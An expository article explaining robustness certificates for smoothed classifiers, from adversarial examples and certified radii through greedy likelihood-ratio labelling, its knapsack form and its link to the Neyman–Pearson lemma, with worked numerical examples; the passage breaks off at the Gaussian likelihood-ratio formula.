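# Likelihood-ratio and greedy labelling certificates for smoothed classifiers

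## Smoothed classifiers and what a certificate promises

A smoothed classifier labels an input by vote. It makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs an ordinary classifier (usually a neural network) on them, and returns the most common label. An alteration too small to see can often change the label a neural network gives an image, and for a large network there is usually no practical way to rule this out for a given image. Smoothing makes it possible to rule this out when the winning label leads by enough. A probability argument then shows that small alterations cannot change the winner, using almost no information about the underlying network. A certificate for an input is a proof that no alteration up to a stated size changes the smoothed classifier's prediction.

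### Adversarial perturbations and failed attacks

In the standard example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered a photograph of a panda to mislead GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network. They computed whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the network's error, then moved every value by 0.007 in that direction. That corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, and a person sees no difference. The label changed from "panda" to "gibbon", according to the caption in the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019). An adversarial perturbation is a small alteration like this one, chosen to change the label. The clean input is the input as observed, here the original photograph, and a perturbed input is a version that an adversary may put in its place.

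Goodfellow and colleagues used a simple sum to explain why such tiny steps are enough. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, and the weights have average absolute value m. Moving every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by εmn. This increase grows with the number of pixels, even though each pixel moves by only ε.

Random changes are not coordinated in this way. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found adversarial perturbations for every sample they tried, and described them as lying in "pockets" that random sampling around an image hardly ever hits. On two small networks for reading handwritten digits, adversarial perturbations averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors. Noise of size 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the networks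 still labelled 51% of them correctly. A smoothed classifier uses this difference by taking a vote over noisy copies of the input.

The obvious way to test whether a network resists perturbations is to attack it, but an attack is a search, and it can fail for reasons unrelated to the network's robustness. The usual attack, projected gradient descent, repeats a step like Goodfellow's many times and pulls the image back whenever it leaves the permitted neighbourhood. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) showed in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* that with a fixed step size the search often ends in a loop, revisiting the same few images. More computing time will not help that search, but a different one might still succeed. They also note that some images need thousands of steps before the label changes, so a search that stops after a hundred would count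 them as robust. Trying every possible perturbation is infeasible, because a digit image in MNIST, a common test set, has 784 pixels. If each may go up one step, down one step or stay the same, there are 3^784 candidates, roughly 10^374.

Defences tested only by attack have a poor record. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine uncertified defences from that year's ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on gradients that gave the attacker's search no useful direction. Better attacks could get around this obstacle. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) tested an image defence that had kept 62% accuracy under a standard battery of attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. A stronger attack reduced its accuracy to 11%. Accuracy under attack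 is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and nobody can tell from the number alone how far apart the two are.

### The vote and the certified radius

Let x be the clean input. The base classifier f is the ordinary classifier that labels each noisy copy. The smoothing distribution φ(x) is the known probability distribution of noisy copies generated from x; for images it is often the image plus independent Gaussian (bell-curve) noise of standard deviation σ on every pixel value. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often under that distribution:

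g(x) = the label c for which Pr[f(φ(x)) = c] is largest.

The winning label A has vote probability p = Pr[f(φ(x)) = A], the probability that the base classifier f gives A to a random noisy copy φ(x) of the clean input x. In practice nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so a usable certificate relies on a statistical lower bound, but the argument is easier to follow if we treat p as known. If A has more than half the vote at a perturbed input x′, it wins there regardless of the number of classes. With three or more classes, A might also win with less than half, so the one-half test is safe but sometimes too strict.

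A certificate also needs a measure of how far x′ is from x:

- The ℓ0 distance is the number of coordinates that differ.
- The ℓ1 distance is the sum of the sizes of the differences.
- The ℓ2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences.
- The ℓ∞ distance is the largest difference in any one coordinate.

Changing four pixel values by 0.1 each gives a distance of 4 in ℓ0, 0.4 in ℓ1, 0.2 in ℓ2 and 0.1 in ℓ∞. The choice of norm determines which changes count as small. A sticker on a stop sign, an example from Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, can change a few pixels by any amount and is small in ℓ0. The panda perturbation is tiny in ℓ∞ but huge in ℓ0. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note that an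 ℓ2 distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by the full 255 brightness steps, a hundred pixels by 25 steps each, or a thousand by 8.

*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) calls a certificate of radius R at x sound if every x′ within distance R of x receives the same prediction as x. The certified radius is the largest distance for which the proof works, and it can be smaller than the distance at which the prediction changes. Cohen and colleagues call such methods conservative because they may fail to certify an input even when no harmful perturbation exists.

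### Unchanged does not mean correct

That definition does not depend on the true label. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) calls a classifier robust on a set of inputs if it gives them all the same label, and robustly correct if that label is also the right one. A smoothed classifier that gave every image the same label would be perfectly robust, even on images where that label was wrong.

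A large certified radius is no evidence that the label is right, and an adversary can exploit this. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, looked for alterations that are large in ℓ2 but still look natural, for instance because they shift colours smoothly across the whole picture. One altered image received a wrong label with a certified radius of 0.24, while the unmodified photograph had a radius of 0.13. Both certificates are true, because the one for the altered image covers only images near it, and the original photograph was too far away to be among them. On CIFAR-10 the attack images had larger radii on average than natural ones at every noise level tested, but on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, they had clearly smaller average radii at the two higher noise levels (0.38 against 0.61 at σ = 0.5).

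Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate at a stated radius. The ImageNet classifier of Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, compared with 67% accuracy without an adversary. The 49% is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack of that size, including attacks not yet invented. Accuracy under a particular attack is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, which therefore lies between the two bounds for the same classifier, test set and kind of perturbation.

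The gap between certified accuracy and measured robustness under attack can be wide and hard to interpret. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports robustness under attack that exceeded certified accuracy in every comparison, by up to 30 percentage points. The paper attributes the gap to a conservative statistical bound based on only 200 noisy copies. That may explain part of it, but the attacks were generated on a substitute model and limited in ℓ∞ norm, while the certificates were for ℓ2. The attack figure also counts only inputs that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. Such a gap could reflect weak attacks or mismatched measurements as easily as a loose certificate.

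### Why moving the input cannot move the vote very far

An example whose input is a single number shows why a certificate is possible. Suppose x = 0 and the smoothing distribution spreads the noisy copies evenly between −1 and 1. The base classifier gives label B to numbers between 0.2 and 0.4 and to numbers above 1, and label A to all others. Between −1 and 1, the numbers labelled B take up a length of 0.2 out of 2, so a noisy copy gets label A with probability p = 0.9.

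Now an adversary moves the input to x′ = 0.3, which is in the pocket, so the base classifier on its own would switch to B. For the smoothed classifier, the noisy copies now lie between −0.7 and 1.3. The base classifier still gives every number on the line the same label as before, but the weights on those labels have changed.

| Noisy copies between | Probability at x = 0 | Probability at x′ = 0.3 | Label from the base classifier |
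|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and −0.7 | 0.15 | 0 | A |
| −0.7 and 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 | A, except B between 0.2 and 0.4 |
| 1 and 1.3 | 0 | 0.15 | B |

B now covers 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 of the length, so A's vote drops from 0.9 to 0.75, and A still wins.

When p = 0.9, this move cannot lower the vote for A below 0.75, whatever the base classifier. The strip that falls out of range holds 0.15 of the clean probability. Even if all of it had gone to A, at least 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.75 of A's support must come from the overlap, and A keeps that support because each noisy copy there is exactly as probable after the move as before. The number and position of the base classifier's pockets don't affect this floor, and the base classifier in the example reaches it exactly. A move of length s in either direction lowers the floor to 0.9 − s/2, which stays above one half for every s below 0.8. The certified radius is therefore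 0.8, and it depends only on p and the width of the noise.

Gaussian noise is harder to account for because its density never reaches zero, so no noisy copy drops out altogether. When the input moves to the right, copies on the left become less probable and copies on the right more probable, by factors that vary from point to point. A rough version of the argument still works for any noise. The vote can fall by at most the share of probability that the distributions before and after the move do not have in common. This bound can be too pessimistic, because for a given p there may be no way to place A's votes so that the whole share is lost.

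To do better one has to answer a precise question. Given only p and the two known distributions φ(x) and φ(x′), how low can the vote for A fall at x′? In symbols, the answer is

ρ(p) = the minimum of Pr[h(φ(x′)) = A] over all classifiers h with Pr[h(φ(x)) = A] = p.

The real base classifier is one of the candidates h, so its vote at x′ is at least ρ(p). If ρ(p) is above one half, the prediction at x′ is A. The quantity ρ(p) is called the pointwise certificate because it concerns one perturbed input at a time. A candidate that attains the minimum is a worst-case classifier. In the example, ρ(0.9) = 0.75 at x′ = 0.3.

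### Where the certificates came from

Noisy voting was used as a heuristic defence before anyone had proved a guarantee for it. In 2018 Lecuyer and colleagues supplied the first certificate using differential privacy, a theory of how to add noise to computations on a database so that changing one record barely changes the distribution of the results. They treated the pixels of an image as the records. Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, obtained a larger radius with Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Both radii were smaller than necessary. For Gaussian noise and ℓ2 distance, Cohen and colleagues then solved exactly for the base classifier that has the observed vote and does worst at the perturbed input. Their radius is tight, meaning that no larger one can be certified from the vote probabilities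 alone. Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, extended the method to other kinds of noise, including noise on discrete data. They grouped the possible noisy copies into regions by the ratio of their likelihood under the clean input's noise to their likelihood under the perturbed input's, and found the worst-case classifier by assigning A to the regions greedily, from the highest ratio down.

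## Finding the worst-case classifier by ratio order

The minimum that defines ρ(p) is taken over every classifier with vote probability p at the clean input, and there are far too many of them to try. The search is still easy, because a classifier affects the minimum only through how often it gives label A to noisy copies with each likelihood ratio (clean probability divided by perturbed probability).

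### From all classifiers to one number per region

Suppose the noise can produce only finitely many noisy copies, or outcomes, z. (For continuous noise the sums below become integrals.) Let h(z) be the probability that a candidate classifier gives label A to outcome z. An ordinary network returns the same label every time it sees the same input, so for such a network h(z) is 0 or 1. Lee and colleagues also admit classifiers that decide partly at random, and then h(z) can take any value in between. The problem becomes:

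minimise Σ h(z) · Pr[φ(x′) = z]

subject to Σ h(z) · Pr[φ(x) = z] = p, with 0 ≤ h(z) ≤ 1 for every z.

The first sum is the vote for A at the perturbed input, and the second is the vote for A at the clean input. Both are linear in the unknown numbers h(z), so this is a linear program. It has one unknown for every outcome, and a black-and-white image of 784 pixels has 2^784 possible noisy copies, which is too many for the standard software that routinely solves linear programs.

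Grouping the outcomes removes this obstacle. A ratio region is a set of outcomes that all have the same likelihood ratio. For regions numbered 1 to n, let aᵢ be the probability that a noisy copy of the clean input lands in region i, and bᵢ the same probability for the perturbed input. Region i then has likelihood ratio ηᵢ = aᵢ/bᵢ.

Within a region, replacing any candidate classifier's values h(z) by their average, weighted by clean probability, doesn't change the region's contribution to the clean vote. It doesn't change the contribution to the perturbed vote either, because every outcome in the region has a perturbed probability equal to its clean probability divided by the same number ηᵢ. For example, a region with ratio 2 might contain two outcomes with clean probabilities 0.2 and 0.1, and so perturbed probabilities 0.1 and 0.05. If a classifier returns A only on the first outcome, the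 region contributes 0.2 to the clean vote and 0.1 to the perturbed vote. The contributions are the same if the classifier returns A with probability 2/3 on both outcomes.

So one number per region is enough: the share gᵢ of region i that receives label A. The program shrinks to

minimise Σ gᵢbᵢ subject to Σ gᵢaᵢ = p, with 0 ≤ gᵢ ≤ 1 for every i.

Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020) state the problem in this form in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*. They point out that the computation a certificate requires depends on how many regions there are and how hard it is to compute the probability of each. For noise that flips bits independently, they need only four regions when x and x′ differ in three bits, however many bits the input has.

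### The greedy rule

Giving A to a piece of region i with clean probability δ adds δ to the clean vote and δ/ηᵢ to the perturbed vote. The clean vote has to reach p, and the aim is to keep the perturbed vote as low as possible, so the cheapest place to start is the region with the highest ratio. Greedy labelling follows from this:

1. Sort the regions so that η₁ ≥ η₂ ≥ … ≥ ηₙ.
2. Give A to whole regions in that order for as long as their total clean probability stays below p.
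3. In the next region, number k, give A only to the share that brings the total to exactly p.
4. Give some other label to everything that remains.

Lee and colleagues prove in their Lemma 2 that this solves the minimisation exactly. Let k be the first region at which the running total a₁ + … + aₖ reaches p. The share of region k that receives A is

gₖ = (p − a₁ − … − aₖ₋₁) / aₖ,

and the pointwise certificate is

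ρ(p) = b₁ + … + bₖ₋₁ + (p − a₁ − … − aₖ₋₁) / ηₖ.

The first part is the perturbed probability of the regions that A covers completely. The second part is the clean probability still needed to reach p, multiplied by region k's ratio of perturbed to clean probability. Once the regions are sorted, a single pass through them gives the answer, which depends on the base classifier only through p.

Here is a complete case with five outcomes, each a region of its own.

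| Outcome | Clean probability | Perturbed probability | Likelihood ratio | Clean total so far | Perturbed total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Let p = 0.80. Outcomes 1 and 2 supply 0.70 of the clean vote and 0.30 of the perturbed vote. The remaining 0.10 of the clean vote comes from outcome 3, whose ratio is 1, so it also adds 0.10 to the perturbed vote. The total perturbed vote is ρ(0.80) = 0.40. Some classifier therefore gives A 80% of the vote at the clean input and only 40% at the perturbed one, so the one-half test fails.

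Now let p = 0.90. Outcomes 1 to 3 supply 0.85 of the clean vote and 0.45 of the perturbed vote. The remaining 0.05 must come from outcome 4, where each unit of clean probability brings 2.5 units of perturbed probability. That adds 0.125, so ρ(0.90) = 0.575. This is more than half, so every classifier with a clean vote of 0.90, including the real one, keeps its majority and its prediction at x′.

In the first case the worst-case classifier labels outcome 3 as A two-thirds of the time, and in the second it labels outcome 4 as A half of the time. These splits make the vote for A exactly p. With discrete noise, a block of probability can share one ratio, and *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) notes that an all-or-nothing rule with a cut-off ratio then cannot, in general, match the required vote. The classifier needs to split at most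 one region.

### Why no other classifier does worse

The proof is an exchange argument. If we start from the greedy classifier and move label A from a slice of some region i to a slice of a lower-ratio region j with the same clean probability δ, the clean vote is still p. The perturbed vote loses δ/ηᵢ and gains δ/ηⱼ. Because ηⱼ is the smaller ratio, the gain is at least as large as the loss, so the exchange cannot lower the perturbed vote. In the example with p = 0.80, moving 0.10 of clean probability from outcome 3 to outcome 4 removes 0.10 from A's perturbed vote and adds 0.25, raising it from 0.40 to 0.55.

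Lee and colleagues handle all such exchanges at once. Let g be the shares of any classifier with clean vote p, let g* be the greedy shares, and write dᵢ = (gᵢ* − gᵢ)aᵢ for the extra clean probability that the greedy classifier gives to A in region i. The dᵢ sum to zero because both classifiers have the same clean vote. They are nonnegative before region k, because the greedy classifier gives A everything there, and nonpositive after region k, because it gives A nothing there. The greedy perturbed vote minus the other one is Σ dᵢ/ηᵢ. Replacing every ηᵢ in this sum with ηₖ lowers no term, because it divides the nonnegative dᵢ before region k by something no larger and the nonpositive dᵢ after region k by something no smaller. The new sum is (Σ dᵢ)/ηₖ = 0, so the original difference is at most zero, and no classifier with clean vote p has a lower perturbed vote than the greedy one.

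Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-Case Robustness of Large Language Models*, give a second proof that uses a Lagrange multiplier, which is in effect a price on clean probability. Call the price μ. For any classifier with clean vote p, the perturbed vote equals

μp + Σ gᵢ(bᵢ − μaᵢ),

since the terms containing μ cancel. The sum is smallest when A covers exactly the regions where the bracket is negative, which are the regions whose ratio exceeds 1/μ. That is the greedy order again, with 1/μ as the cut-off, and at the cut-off itself the bracket is zero and any share does equally well.

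This version also lets anyone check a certificate without trusting the program that produced it. For every μ ≥ 0, the perturbed vote is at least

μp − Σ max(μaᵢ − bᵢ, 0).

With p = 0.90 and μ = 2.5, the three positive terms are 0.90, 0.55 and 0.225, so the bound is 2.25 − 1.675 = 0.575, which equals the greedy value. Other values of μ also give valid bounds, but they may be lower. At μ = 1, the formula subtracts from p the probability that the two distributions do not have in common, which is 0.40 here. This gives the rough bound that works for any noise. At p = 0.90 the rough bound is 0.50, just too low to certify the prediction, whereas the exact bound of 0.575 is high enough. For p between 0.70 and 0.85, the rough and exact bounds agree because the region being split has ratio 1, which makes 1 the best value of μ.

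### Ratios of infinity and zero

An outcome that can occur under the clean input's noise but never under the perturbed input's has an infinite ratio, so it comes first in the order. Giving it label A adds nothing to the perturbed vote. If the infinite-ratio outcomes have total clean probability a₁, then ρ(p) = 0 for every p up to a₁, and certification is possible only when p exceeds a₁.

At the other end, an outcome that occurs only under the perturbed input's noise has ratio zero. Labelling it A would add to the perturbed vote but not to the clean vote, so the worst-case classifier always gives it another label. The formula never divides by a zero ratio, because region k must have some clean probability and a zero-ratio region has none. Outcomes that neither noise can produce don't affect the result, so their ratio can take any value.

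In the earlier example of noise spread evenly between −1 and 1, with an input that moves from 0 to 0.3, the strip that drops out of range has an infinite ratio, the overlap has ratio 1, and the strip from 1 to 1.3 that comes into range has ratio zero. Greedy labelling fills the first strip, which adds no probability at the shifted input, and then the overlap, which adds as much probability at the shifted input as at the clean one. This reproduces the floor of 0.75 for p = 0.9. Even a unanimous vote guarantees only ρ(1) = 0.85, since the base classifier might give another label to everything beyond 1, where no noisy copy of the clean input falls. If the input moves by 1 or more, the overlap shrinks to half or less, and the one-half test fails for every p.

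### Why a larger vote gives a larger certificate

If p rises by a small amount, the greedy classifier gives A a little more of region k, and the perturbed vote rises by 1/ηₖ times that amount. Since 1/ηₖ is never negative, ρ never falls as p rises. In the five-outcome example, ρ rises at a rate of 0.25 while outcome 1 is filling up, then at about 0.67, 1, 2.5 and finally 6. Its graph is made of straight segments, each steeper than the one before, so an additional point of vote share raises ρ most when the vote is already nearly unanimous.

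Lee and colleagues state that ρ is continuous and never decreases, and that it increases strictly if no ratio is infinite, because ρ then has no flat stretch at zero. If no ratio is zero either, ρ rises from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 1 and takes every value in between exactly once.

Because ρ never decreases as p rises, replacing p with its statistical lower bound gives a valid, if slightly pessimistic, certificate. The same property allows the calculation to run backwards to find the threshold probability, the value of p at which ρ(p) equals one half. This value depends only on the noise and the two inputs. Going down the table, the perturbed total is 0.45 after outcome 3, and the clean total is 0.85. The remaining 0.05 needed to reach 0.5 comes from outcome 4, where it corresponds to 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 of clean probability, so the threshold probability is 0.85 + 0.02 = 0.87. Any base classifier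 whose vote at x exceeds 0.87 passes the test at x′, without the need to solve the minimisation again for each one.

### More than two labels

The one-half test is too strict when the votes against A are spread over several labels, because it counts them all as votes for a single rival. Bojchevski and colleagues therefore bound the margin, which is the vote for A minus the vote for its strongest rival, both at the perturbed input.

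The worst case for a rival label uses the opposite order from A's. Suppose no rival has probability above q at the clean input. The classifier that gives a rival the most probability at the perturbed input x′ assigns it outcomes from the lowest ratio upwards, where each unit of clean probability corresponds to the most probability at x′, until the rival's clean total reaches q. Label A is still assigned regions from the highest ratio downwards until its clean total reaches p. Because p + q is at most 1, the two assignments do not overlap, so a single classifier can minimise A's probability at x′ while maximising the rival's. The certificate holds if A's probability at x′ is still the larger.

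In the five-outcome example, let p = 0.82. Outcomes 1 and 2 and 0.12 of outcome 3 give A a perturbed vote of 0.42, so the one-half test fails. Suppose, however, that every rival has clean probability at most 0.05. A rival's vote at x′ is then largest when it has all of outcome 5, which has clean probability 0.05 and perturbed probability 0.30. A wins by at least 0.42 to 0.30, so the prediction is certified. Any limit on the rivals below 0.098 would also suffice, because beyond 0.05 a rival gains votes from outcome 4 at a rate of 2.5 and ties with A at 0.098.

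If one rival holds all of the remaining 0.18, the worst-case classifier assigns it outcomes 5 and 4 and 0.03 of outcome 3. Its perturbed vote is then 0.58, which equals 1 − 0.42, so the comparison reduces to the one-half test. The multi-class test is therefore never worse than the one-half test when the vote probabilities are known.

Comparing A with a rival class requires a region that the simpler one-half test can ignore, the outcomes with ratio zero. These add nothing to A's worst case, but the worst-case classifier can assign them to a rival without using any of the rival's clean probability. Bojchevski and colleagues make this point for noise that only deletes bits, where there are three regions and the one-half test uses two. Leaving the region out can produce a false certificate. In the example with noise between −1 and 1 and a move of 0.3, suppose A has clean probability 0.40 and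 the strongest rival 0.15. A's floor at x′ is 0.25. If the strip between 1 and 1.3 were left out, the rival's maximum would appear to be 0.15 and A would be declared safe. The strip adds another 0.15, so the rival can reach 0.30 and beat A.

The multi-class test requires an upper estimate for the rivals as well as a lower estimate for A. Lee and colleagues use the one-half test because reliable estimates for every label are hard to get from samples. Bojchevski and colleagues estimate every label, but they have to widen each estimate a little so that all of them hold at once, which reduces the lower estimate for A. On Cora-ML, a network of papers linked by citations, the multi-class test certified a larger share of papers at most of the smaller radii, and the one-half test certified a larger share at the larger radii. The average difference was only 0.012, in favour of the multi-class test.

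### The same problem as a knapsack

Chen and colleagues describe the minimisation as a knapsack problem, the textbook task of choosing items for a bag of limited capacity. Each outcome is an item whose weight is its clean probability and whose value is its perturbed probability, and the bag's capacity is p. The goal here is to minimise the total value while filling the bag exactly, whereas the usual task is to maximise the value and allows spare room. Without the requirement to fill the bag, the best choice would be to leave it empty, which corresponds to a classifier that never outputs A.

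If items can be cut into pieces, this is a fractional knapsack problem, and the standard exact solution is to pack items in order of value per unit of weight. Chen and colleagues define the trading rate as perturbed probability divided by clean probability. This is the reciprocal of the likelihood ratio, so packing in increasing order of trading rate is the same as greedy labelling in decreasing order of likelihood ratio.

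A deterministic classifier assigns label A to each outcome either always or never, so the task becomes a 0-1 knapsack, where items cannot be split. The minimum is now taken over a subset of the original classifiers, so it cannot be lower than ρ(p). The five-outcome example gives the following bounds on the perturbed vote.

| Clean vote p | Bound if outcomes can be split | Bound for a deterministic classifier | Outcomes that receive A in the deterministic case |
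|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 1, 2 and 4 |
| 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 0.90 | 0.575 | 0.75 | 1, 2, 3 and 5 |
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1, 2, 3 and 4 |

At p = 0.80, only one set of whole outcomes has a clean probability of exactly 0.80. It keeps 0.55 of the vote at x′, so a deterministic classifier passes a test that the fractional bound fails. At 0.85 and 0.95, the greedy classifier finishes on a whole outcome and the two bounds are equal, so Chen and colleagues overstate the result when they call the deterministic bound strictly better.

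The deterministic bound is harder to compute because packing by ratio no longer works in general: the best whole items by ratio may not add up to p. Chen and colleagues instead use dynamic programming. Their algorithm goes through the outcomes one at a time, comparing the best selections with and without each new outcome, and records the lowest value found for each total weight reached so far. The running time is proportional to the number of outcomes times the number of different total weights. In the example, all the probabilities are multiples of 0.05, so there are 21 possible totals. If the probabilities have no common unit, the number of totals can double with each outcome.

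A second difficulty affects any use with a real network. The deterministic bound can fall when p rises, so a lower estimate of p is not a safe substitute for p. In the table, the bound drops from 0.55 at p = 0.80 to 0.45 at p = 0.85. Someone who knows only that the vote is at least 0.80 has to take the lowest bound over all votes from 0.80 upwards, which is 0.45, too low for a certificate.

The gain also depends on individual outcomes having large probabilities. Suppose outcome 3 were split into two outcomes, with probabilities 0.10 and 0.05 under both distributions. They have the same ratio and form one region, so ρ(p) does not change for any p. But a deterministic classifier with p = 0.80 can now assign A to outcomes 1 and 2 and the larger piece, which gives a perturbed vote of 0.40, the same as the fractional bound. With continuous noise, a deterministic classifier can divide any region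 in any proportion by drawing a boundary through it, so the two bounds are equal.

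## How the argument relates to the Neyman–Pearson lemma

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about hypothesis tests, solves the minimisation that defines ρ(p).

### Two errors and the most powerful test

A hypothesis test is a rule for deciding whether an observation came from one known probability distribution (the null hypothesis) or another (the alternative). The statistician chooses a set of possible observations, called the rejection region, and rejects the null hypothesis if the observation falls in it. A type I error is rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true, and a type II error is keeping it when the alternative is true. The significance level is the type I error rate that the statistician allows. The power of a test is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when the alternative is true, which is 1 minus the type II error rate.

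Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, compared the two errors a test can make to convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one. Which is worse depends on the punishment and the danger to the public, and they left that balance to the investigator. Shrinking the rejection region can lower the type I error rate as far as the investigator likes. But many regions have the same type I error rate, and they can differ widely in power. Neyman and Pearson looked for the region with the most power at a given type I error rate. Statisticians now call a test with such a region most powerful.

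In one of Neyman and Pearson's examples, five measurements from a normal distribution with a known mean are used to test whether the standard deviation is larger than supposed. They compare two tests, each with a type I error rate of 1%. If the standard deviation is twice the supposed value, a test based on squared distances from the known mean misses this 42% of the time. A test based on the sample variance, which uses squared distances from the sample average instead, misses it 49% of the time.

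Let a(z) be the density of observation z under the null hypothesis and b(z) its density under the alternative. Suppose a rejection region W contains exactly the observations with a(z) ≤ k·b(z), for some positive constant k. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other region with the same null probability has more power than W.

The 1933 proof compares W with any rival region V that has the same null probability, and first sets aside the part they share. The leftover parts have the same null probability, m. Every observation in W's leftover part satisfies b(z) ≥ a(z)/k, so that part has probability at least m/k under the alternative. V's leftover part lies outside W, where b(z) < a(z)/k, so its probability under the alternative is at most m/k. Putting the shared part back adds the same amount to both, so W is at least as powerful as V. In the five-outcome example, outcomes 4 and 5 form such a region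 W, with clean probability 0.15 and perturbed probability 0.55. Outcome 3 alone also has clean probability 0.15, but its perturbed probability is only 0.15.

### From testing to certification

A classifier that either gives or withholds label A is a hypothesis test on one noisy copy of an input. The null hypothesis is that the copy came from the clean input, the alternative is that it came from the perturbed input, and withholding A counts as rejecting the null.

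| Hypothesis testing | Certification | Five outcomes, p = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Null hypothesis | The noisy copy came from φ(x) | Clean probabilities |
| Alternative | The noisy copy came from φ(x′) | Perturbed probabilities |
| Keeping the null hypothesis | Returning label A | Outcomes 1 and 2, and two-thirds of 3 |
| Rejecting it | Returning another label | Outcomes 4 and 5, and one-third of 3 |
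| Type I error rate | 1 − p | 0.20 |
| Power of the most powerful test | 1 − ρ(p) | 0.60 |
| Type II error rate of that test | ρ(p) | 0.40 |

The most powerful test at level 0.20 rejects first where the likelihood ratio is lowest. Rejecting on outcomes 5 and 4 uses 0.15 of the allowed type I error and gives a power of 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55. The test uses the remaining 0.05 of type I error on outcome 3, where the ratio is 1, so the power rises by 0.05 to 0.60. The type II error rate is therefore 0.40, which equals the value of ρ(0.80) found by greedy labelling, starting from the other end of the list.

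In general, ρ(p) is the type II error rate of the most powerful test whose type I error rate is 1 − p. The one-half test certifies the prediction at x′ exactly when this most powerful test has power below one half. In the example, the power reaches one half at a type I error rate of 0.13, which corresponds to the threshold probability of 0.87. In differential privacy, the curve of lowest type II error rates over all type I error rates is called a trade-off function.

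Lee et al. and Bojchevski et al. also describe the minimisation as likelihood ratio testing, but at "significance level p" rather than 1 − p. This wording fits if returning A counts as rejecting the null hypothesis, because the type I error rate is then p and the minimisation looks for the least powerful test at that level. Swapping the two decisions turns this into the most powerful test at level 1 − p, so both descriptions give the same number. Using the most powerful test at level p mixes the two descriptions and gives the wrong number. In the example, the most powerful test at level 0.80 has a type II error rate of 0.05 instead of the correct 0.40.

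### The lemma in the Gaussian proof

Cohen and colleagues base their Gaussian certificate on their Lemma 3, which they call "essentially a restatement" of the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Let X be a noisy copy of the clean input and Y a noisy copy of the perturbed input. Their ratio is the perturbed density divided by the clean density, the reciprocal of the likelihood ratio used here. Let S be the set of outcomes where their ratio is at most some positive t, so that S contains the outcomes with the highest likelihood ratios. By the first part of the lemma, if a classifier h assigns label A to X at least as often as X falls in S, then it assigns A to Y at least as often as Y falls in S.

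The second part reverses the inequalities. It uses the outcomes where the perturbed density is at least t times the clean density to give an upper bound on how often a classifier can return a label at the perturbed input. Cohen and colleagues identify this part with the classical lemma, since an upper bound on how often a test rejects under the alternative is an upper bound on its power. They use the first part to find the lowest possible vote for A at x′, and the second to find the highest possible vote for a rival.

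To prove the first part, they compare the classifier with the set S. Outcomes in S that receive A contribute equally to both sides and cancel. The outcomes outside S that receive A raise the classifier's perturbed vote above the perturbed probability of S, and the outcomes in S that receive another label lower it. Outside S, each unit of clean probability corresponds to more than t units of perturbed probability, and inside S to at most t units. It follows that

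Pr[h(Y) = A] − Pr[Y ∈ S] ≥ t · (Pr[h(X) = A] − Pr[X ∈ S]).

The right-hand side is nonnegative because the lemma assumes that h assigns A to X at least as often as X falls in S.

The proof of Lemma 3 is close to the exchange proof for greedy labelling. Both convert clean probability into perturbed probability at a single rate, which is t in Lemma 3 and 1/ηₖ in the exchange proof. Lemma 3 doesn't require a list of regions, so it applies directly to continuous densities. It also assumes only that the clean vote is at least the probability of S, so a statistical lower bound can replace p.

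The lemma's conclusion is weaker when no set S has clean probability exactly p. In the five-outcome example with p = 0.90, the largest usable S consists of outcomes 1 to 3, with clean probability 0.85. The lemma then guarantees a perturbed vote of 0.45, which is too small for a certificate, although the exact minimum is 0.575. The missing 0.125 comes from the right-hand side of the inequality in the proof, t × 0.05. S is the same set for every t from 1 to just below 2.5, so this term can be arbitrarily close to 0.125. Adding it to Pr[Y ∈ S] gives the greedy formula for ρ(p). Cohen and colleagues can drop the term without weakening their result because, for Gaussian noise, they can choose S so that the term is zero.

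### Why discrete noise needs a randomised test

For Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ and a perturbed input x′ = x + δ, the likelihood ratio of an outcome z is

η(z) = exp((‖δ‖² − 2δ·(z − x)) / (2σ²)),

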